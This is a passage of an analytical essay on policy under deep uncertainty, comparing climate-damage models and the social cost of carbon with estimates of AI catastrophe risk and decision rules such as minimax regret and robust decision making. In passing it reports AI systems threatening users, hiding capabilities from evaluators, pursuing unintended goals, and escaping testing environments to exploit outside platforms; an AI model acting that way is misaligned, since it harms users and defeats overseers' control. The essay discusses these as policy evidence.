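Nordhaus seems right that an infinite answer can't guide a budget. Jones's AI model avoids an infinite answer in the way Weitzman suggested, by putting a finite value on a life. But unlikely disasters can still dominate a finite total. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a damage curve that is close to Nordhaus's at low temperatures but reaches a 50% loss at 6 °C.

| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
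|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4.5 °C | 7.0% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% |

Suppose there is a 95% chance of 3 °C of warming and a 5% chance of 6 °C. With η at 2, people should be willing to give up 3.6% of output for certain to avoid this gamble on the DICE curve, and 7.3% on Weitzman's. The small chance of 6 °C accounts for half a point of the first figure and 4.4 points of the second. Data from a world that has warmed by less than 2 °C cannot show which curve is right.

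Climate scientists have become more certain about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. In 2009 Weitzman read the published studies as giving about a 5% chance that it would exceed 7 °C. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the 90% range at 2 to 5 °C, after researchers had combined evidence from ancient climates, recent warming and the study of clouds. There is no comparable evidence to narrow the estimated probability of extreme outcomes in models of AI catastrophe.

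### A false sense of precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued more broadly in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that we learn "very little" from the models. He said modellers can get almost any result because they choose the discount rate freely and invent damage equations with no theory or data behind them. He called the models close to useless for policy because they create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

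Much of the evidence supports him. The climate-economics model DICE-2023 puts the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $32 with a 5% discount rate and $485 with a 1% rate. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* gives optimal warming of 1.1 to 3.5 °C, depending on the cost of cutting emissions and the discount rate.

Defenders of the models answer that any climate policy implies some value for the damage, and that a stated equation lets critics find the weak part and replace it. Hänsel and colleagues did that, and Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled their own damage coefficient. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes and the cost of avoiding them. The average harm from a tonne of CO2 in his survey was above $200, or between $80 and $100 once he dropped outliers and kept the more confident experts.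 Those figures fall within the models' range, but like other expert estimates they have no equations for critics to correct. Pindyck's criticism is a good reason to distrust a single figure from DICE, but a weaker reason to give up the equations.

### From a model to a rule

American agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, so they need a price for the harm from carbon dioxide. This price, called the social cost of carbon, is the harm from emitting one extra tonne, added up over future years and discounted to the present. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards that gave carbon cuts no value, and wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". The government then estimated it by averaging the results of DICE and two similar models.

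| Year | Central figure per tonne | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Three models, 3% discount rate |
| 2017 | A few dollars | Only damage inside the United States, with rates of 3% and 7% |
| 2021 | $51 | Return to worldwide damage and 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | New models from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2% |
| 2025 | None | Agencies told not to put a price on emissions |

The 2023 figure was close to the $185 in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022). Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% in DICE-2023 doubles that model's estimate, so discounting probably explains about half of the proportional rise from $51. The rest came from newer estimates of damage, growth and climate.

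In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that set the figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies that even where courts require them to count emissions, they should not convert the tonnes into dollars, because the uncertainties are too great. He listed eight, including damages, economic growth and the discount rate. He argued that comparing highly uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs misleads the public.

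Pindyck's argument doesn't support this conclusion, though the reasoning sounds like his. A sum in dollars usually counts an unpriced benefit as zero, which is itself an estimate and lies outside the 90% range of $44 to $413 per tonne of CO2 in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Uncertainty about a harm is a reason to show the range, and Weitzman's argument implies that more uncertainty should often raise the price.

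The change affects large decisions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its climate rules. Trump said the repeal would eliminate $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that other costs exceed those savings in the agency's own analysis. In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants and claimed savings of up to $310 billion. The agency had estimated in 2024 that those standards would prevent 1.38 billion tonnes of emissions by 2047. That reduction is worth about $262 billion at $190 a tonne, about $70 billion at $51 a tonne, and nothing if the analysis puts no price on emissions.

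Britain prices carbon without a damage equation. In 2009, the government stopped valuing carbon by its estimated harm and began using the cost of the measures needed to stay within the legal emissions limit Parliament had set the year before. That cost came to about £245 a tonne for 2021. Officials still need models, but mostly of heat pumps and power stations, whose costs engineers can check. The moral choices and guesses about extreme damage go into setting the limit, which Parliament debates and can change.

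A government could try the same with AI by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe and finding the cheapest way to stay under it. But nobody can measure that probability the way officials count tonnes of carbon dioxide. The government would have to limit something observable instead, such as how often evaluators catch an AI system hiding what it can do, and it would need another model to relate that to the probability of catastrophe.

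## How should the stakes change the evidence required?

A government that can't measure the probability of an AI catastrophe can still work out how high it would have to be for a policy to pay off. A policy is worth its cost if

risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose a policy costs 1 and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 200. If the chance without the policy is p, the policy lowers it by p/2, so it breaks even when p/2 × 200 = 1, or p = 1%. A minister then only needs to know whether p is above 1%, not whether it is 5% or 20%.

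Suppose four models give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 20%. Two are below the break-even point and two are above it, so counting the models on each side gives a tie. The table gives the expected cost and regret of each choice under each model. Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best one available if that model is right.

| Catastrophe probability | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | Regret from acting | Regret from not acting |
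|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 21 | 40 | 0 | 19 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 0.9 for acting and 19 for not acting, so the rule favours acting. Giving the models equal weight also favours acting, because their average probability is 6.4%, which makes the expected cost 7.4 with the policy and 12.8 without it. Both methods lead to acting because a needless policy wastes at most 1, while failing to adopt a needed one could lose 19.

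### One model can decide the answer

A single outlying model can decide the result under either rule. Suppose 99 models give a probability of 0.1% and one gives 20%. Minimax regret still favours acting, because it ignores how many models there are and how credible each one is. The average probability is 0.3%, so averaging favours doing nothing. But if the outlier gave 100%, the average would rise to 1.1% and favour acting, even though the risk is a tenth of the break-even point in the other 99 models.

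*Dark Speculation* considers what happens when people overestimate a "red line event", a danger grave enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI. To guard against this, it proposes separating the people who write catastrophe scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their odds, so that a sceptical reader assesses each vivid story. This works only if the underwriters don't share the writers' fears.

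Raising the stakes has a similar effect to adding an extreme model. If the loss is 200,000 instead of 200, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.001%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Weitzman's argument about climate change has the same difficulty when the possible loss has no upper limit.

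But huge stakes don't show which policy to choose. As the possible loss grows, the policy's own cost matters less, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether the policy lowers or raises the risk. Suppose a fifth model puts the probability at 20% and implies that the policy would raise it to 30%, perhaps by driving AI development to less careful companies. The expected cost is then 61 with the policy and 40 without it, so acting has a regret of 21. Minimax regret now favours doing nothing, and the average of the five models favours acting by only 0.12.

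Precautions sometimes backfire. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that an atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive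 risk.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting the claim that the evidence supports that number. The philosopher Heather Douglas strengthened this reply in 2000 with studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and how the pathologists classified them could lead to too much regulation or too little. A minister who read only the final count would not know that the pathologists had made this choice. Douglas holds that values may influence how much evidence is enough, but must never serve as evidence.

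Jones made this kind of choice when he used an extinction risk of 0–2% to keep his safety budget conservative. Using that range guards against wasting money, but not against extinction.

In the example, a more costly policy requires stronger evidence. Suppose that either the 0.1% model or the 20% model is right. Halving the risk is worth 0.1 in the first case and 20 in the second. A policy that halves the risk at cost c is worthwhile if the probability that the 20% model is right exceeds (c − 0.1)/19.9.

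| Cost of halving the risk | How likely the 20% model must be |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 19 | 95% |

People who demand proof before any action are treating every policy as if it belonged in the last row.

Modellers can help by reporting what they don't know. The economist Charles Manski criticizes analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on flimsy assumptions. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate, given without a range, that the health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski recommends starting with the range that weak, believable assumptions support, and narrowing it only with stronger, openly stated assumptions. In the example, he would want the minister to see a range of 0.1% to 20%, not a single figure of 6.4%. The minister can still choose a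 policy with a range that wide, because minimax regret uses only its two ends.

### When to wait and learn

Learning more before acting is attractive if a mistake would be hard to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has a drawback that is easy to miss, because people lose the chance to use what they learn later.

Suppose the danger and the policy's protection are spread evenly over ten years, the four original models are equally credible, and a one-year study would show which one is right. The table gives the average regret compared with knowing the right model from the start.

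| Policy that halves the risk | Act at once | Study for a year first | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 a year and can stop at any time | 0.035 | 0.575 | 5.75 |
| Costs 1 in a single payment | 0.35 | 0.625 | 5.75 |
| Costs 10 in a single payment | 6.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the policy is cheap and reversible, the government should start it and run the study at the same time. If it requires a single payment of 1, waiting for the study is better only if the study takes less than about seven months. If it costs 10, studying first is the best choice and acting at once is the worst, because the expense is worthwhile only under the 20% model.

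The table assumes that the study will reveal which model is right. If it doesn't, the study only causes delay. METR's measurements changed forecasts of AI progress within months, but nobody has proposed a comparable study that would distinguish a 0.1% catastrophe probability from a 20% one. Research that doesn't identify the right model can still be worth funding. *Dark Speculation* recommends continuing to write and price scenarios as long as another round is worth more than it costs. The value of a round includes better estimates, ideas for preventing the harm and the options it keeps open.

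Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. A government that limits open AI models can lift the limit later, although its citizens won't get back the benefits they missed.

### Policies that do tolerably well everywhere

The rules so far take the list of policies as given. A different approach looks for a better policy. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that uses computers to improve decisions instead of predictions. Analysts usually begin with the most likely future and look for the best policy in it. In robust decision making they begin with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails:

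1. Officials and interested parties agree on goals, candidate policies and the uncertainties that matter.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, often with several models.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make a policy fail.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and repeat the process.

Lempert's organisation, the RAND Corporation, used the method in the 2000s on a southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did badly when the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. Saving more water early, and adding other supplies only if monitoring showed a need, made failures much rarer. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends the approach for deeply uncertain futures. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on LessWrong,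 argues for applying this family of methods to AI.

The five models in the example can show what the method adds. Call the original policy the strict rule, and suppose officials design a milder one. It also costs 1 and removes only a quarter of the risk, but it doesn't drive developers elsewhere.

| Model | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from strict rule | Regret from milder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
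| 0.1% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 19 | 0 | 10 |
| 20%, and the strict rule backfires | 9 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The milder rule is the best choice in only one model, but it has the smallest average regret and the smallest maximum regret. To find it, the officials had to notice how the strict rule could fail, but they didn't need a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

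Robust decision making still depends on which futures the analysts include. If nobody had considered that the strict rule could drive developers elsewhere, it would have looked almost perfect. Somebody must also decide what counts as failure, which is another judgement about inductive risk. Lempert wants the public involved for reasons like these, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using many models and working out robust solutions with the people those solutions affect.

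### Are the probabilities any use?

These methods all need probabilities of catastrophe, even if only as a range. In their essay on unreliable risk probabilities, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that existing estimates can supply even a range, because a probability is a guess unless past cases or a reliable theory support it.

In the example, the policy would depend on whose estimate the minister trusted. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%. The break-even point of 1% lies between them. A minister who gave the two estimates equal weight would act, and would decline to act only if she gave the forecasters' estimate more than three times as much weight as the experts'.

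Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the forecasters more, but they argue that even a good record is no evidence that their extinction estimates are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. Distinguishing them with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts on one common scoring rule and about a trillion on another. The numbers are that large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions about events with a true probability below 1%, one or two thousand forecasts would be enough on the first rule. Such a test could show who exaggerates small risks in general, but people would still have to assume that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to AI.

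The essay also gives reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal loyalty to a group. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to guess high.

A reader commenting on the essay raises a more basic objection. The break-even rule depends on how much risk a policy would remove, which means comparing the world with the policy to the world without it. That comparison is easy to imagine for an asteroid. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean. Even an accurate probability of catastrophe therefore can't justify any particular policy on its own.

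Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have never waited for exact numbers. He points to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where officials acted on risks they could only estimate. He also thinks human extinction from AI is less unprecedented than it looks, because we can estimate the chance of each stage from related cases and multiply the results. AI already beats people at chess and Go, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. These precedents help to show that each stage is possible, but they hardly determine whether the combined probability is 0.1% or 20%, which matters more.

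Tokson recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, but the result depends on how "worst case" is defined. If it means the worst thing that could happen, the strict rule loses, because the government could bear the rule's cost of 1 and still suffer the catastrophe, for a total of 201 instead of 200. Read this way, maximin rejects any precaution that is less than perfect. If it means the highest expected cost under any model, the strict rule wins under the four original models, with a cost of 21 compared with 40 without it. Adding the model in which the rule backfires raises the rule's figure to 61, so it loses. Maximin therefore supports regulation only if regulation is unlikely to make things worse.

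Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk of extinction, and they promise to argue the point in a later essay. The commenter who wanted policies to work at high risk as well as low also noticed that this claim fits poorly with the rest of their argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy increases it.

### Does waiting for evidence bias the answer?

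Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because much of the evidence comes from companies that regulation would affect. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to write about dangers, because a court might later see what they wrote. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a record without disasters can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

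Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. In both cases, the danger turned out to be real. To know how often demands for evidence are a mistake, we would also need to count cases like swine flu, where more patience would have helped. Still, the tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that a request for evidence can be a delaying tactic, so it matters who makes the request and whether they are helping to collect the evidence.

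Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 examples of process rules, including registering large models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports.

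The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric makes it seem. The scholars whom Casper and colleagues criticize had asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and had also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Process rules can have drawbacks too. Companies may write their documents to satisfy lawyers, and a government that collects reports needs staff who can understand them.

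In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mostly requires disclosure. It followed the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on history and simulations as well as experiments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem SB 53 addresses as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can lock in bad policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. It argues that SB 53 responds to this dilemma by generating evidence for later decisions.

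In November 2026 California proposed going further, with mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The Governor's office, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The proposals respond to these incidents rather than to an estimated probability of catastrophe. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of an AI system, but weaker evidence about how far such a failure could spread.

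### Acting on a flawed forecast

The exchange over AI 2027 raised the same issue for individuals. titotal found serious faults in the forecast's equations but objected most to people basing life decisions on it. At the end of the critique, titotal advised people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could backfire badly.

Defenders of such forecasts answered that doing nothing also depends on a model, usually the unstated one that the future will resemble the present. They thought most people were reacting too little to AI. Some of the decisions at issue, such as saving less for a few years or having children later, were reasonable hedges that do no irreversible damage if AI develops slowly. The defenders added that AI policy may have no plan that works well whether AI develops quickly or slowly. On their view, someone who expects human-level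 AI within a few years should go into state politics or seek influence with the current government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years should build up expertise first. A compromise could be poor in both cases, so even rough evidence about which future is likelier, and what each plan would achieve in it, can justify changing the choice.

The reply is strongest for a person, who has only one career. A government can pay for emergency planning and long-term research at the same time, so it can find robust plans more easily. The advice to avoid disastrous mistakes is still good for both, as long as people apply it to inaction too. By late 2026, measured AI progress had supported the forecasters' expectation of fast progress better than it had supported their equations. The model's faults were a good reason not to rely on its dates, but they were not evidence that AI would develop slowly.

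### One number in law

Legislators have already put a very simple toy model into law. Its only input is the computing power used to train an AI model, and its conclusion is that AI models trained with more than a certain amount need extra scrutiny.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What follows | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and must do more if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
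| Exceptions | A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold | None for individual models |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | The state legislature, by passing a new law |

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that regulators have been able to enforce the European rules on AI models since August 2026. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026, and it will apply in full in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often use a high training threshold, so the higher American figure is typical. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing power of the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to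 2024. At that pace, training runs would cover the gap between the two thresholds in about a year and a half.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. As algorithms improve, models below a threshold can do what once took a model above it, and a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are no longer advanced. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing power used for the original training run and later fine-tuning, but not what a model uses while it works on a problem. Still, officials can check computing power before a model exists, which they can't do with a probability of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, because the worst result of an error is some unnecessary paperwork. That is true when a threshold covers a model by mistake, but when it misses a dangerous model, the developer doesn't have to complete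 the paperwork that might have revealed the danger.

The two laws provide different ways to correct errors in the threshold. The Commission can correct a single case without changing the threshold, and can also adjust the threshold as technology changes. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the removal of that power among the changes made to answer opponents.

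California's slower procedure is adequate while the 10²⁶ threshold triggers only reports and fines of up to $1 million. If the state used the same threshold to decide which companies it could order to shut down a model, an outdated number would do much more harm, and the state would need a faster way to correct it.

### Matching the action to the evidence

The four steps of policy weight can now have standards attached to them.

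| Step | What the toy models should show | What else a government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A catastrophe is possible on assumptions that are not absurd | Nothing more |
| Research or monitoring | Credible models fall on both sides of the break-even point | A study or measurement that could change the decision |
| Reversible rules | The policy has a small regret in most models, including some in which it backfires | A trigger that officials can check, and a procedure for revising it |
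| Costly or irreversible action | The benefit exceeds the cost in most credible models, and those models have different structures | Observations that support the mechanism, and evidence that the action lowers the risk |

The standards rise because the harm from a mistake does, as in the calculation where the alarming model had to be 4.5% likely to justify a policy costing 1 and 95% likely to justify one costing 19. A government need not work through the standards in order. If a danger is growing quickly and no study could resolve the disagreement, doing so uses up the time in which action would help. In the earlier example, studying the expensive policy first is no better than never acting if the answer takes more than five years.

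A government can also require different amounts of evidence for creating a power and for using it. A law that lets officials order a shutdown does little harm when it passes, so it needs about as much evidence as other reversible rules. Using that power on a widely used AI system could do a great deal of harm, so that decision belongs in the last row. Legislators can write the evidence required for using the power into the law, such as confirmation that a system has escaped a company's control and that the company has failed to contain it. That would settle the standard before an emergency, when neither the company nor the officials know whose interests it will serve.
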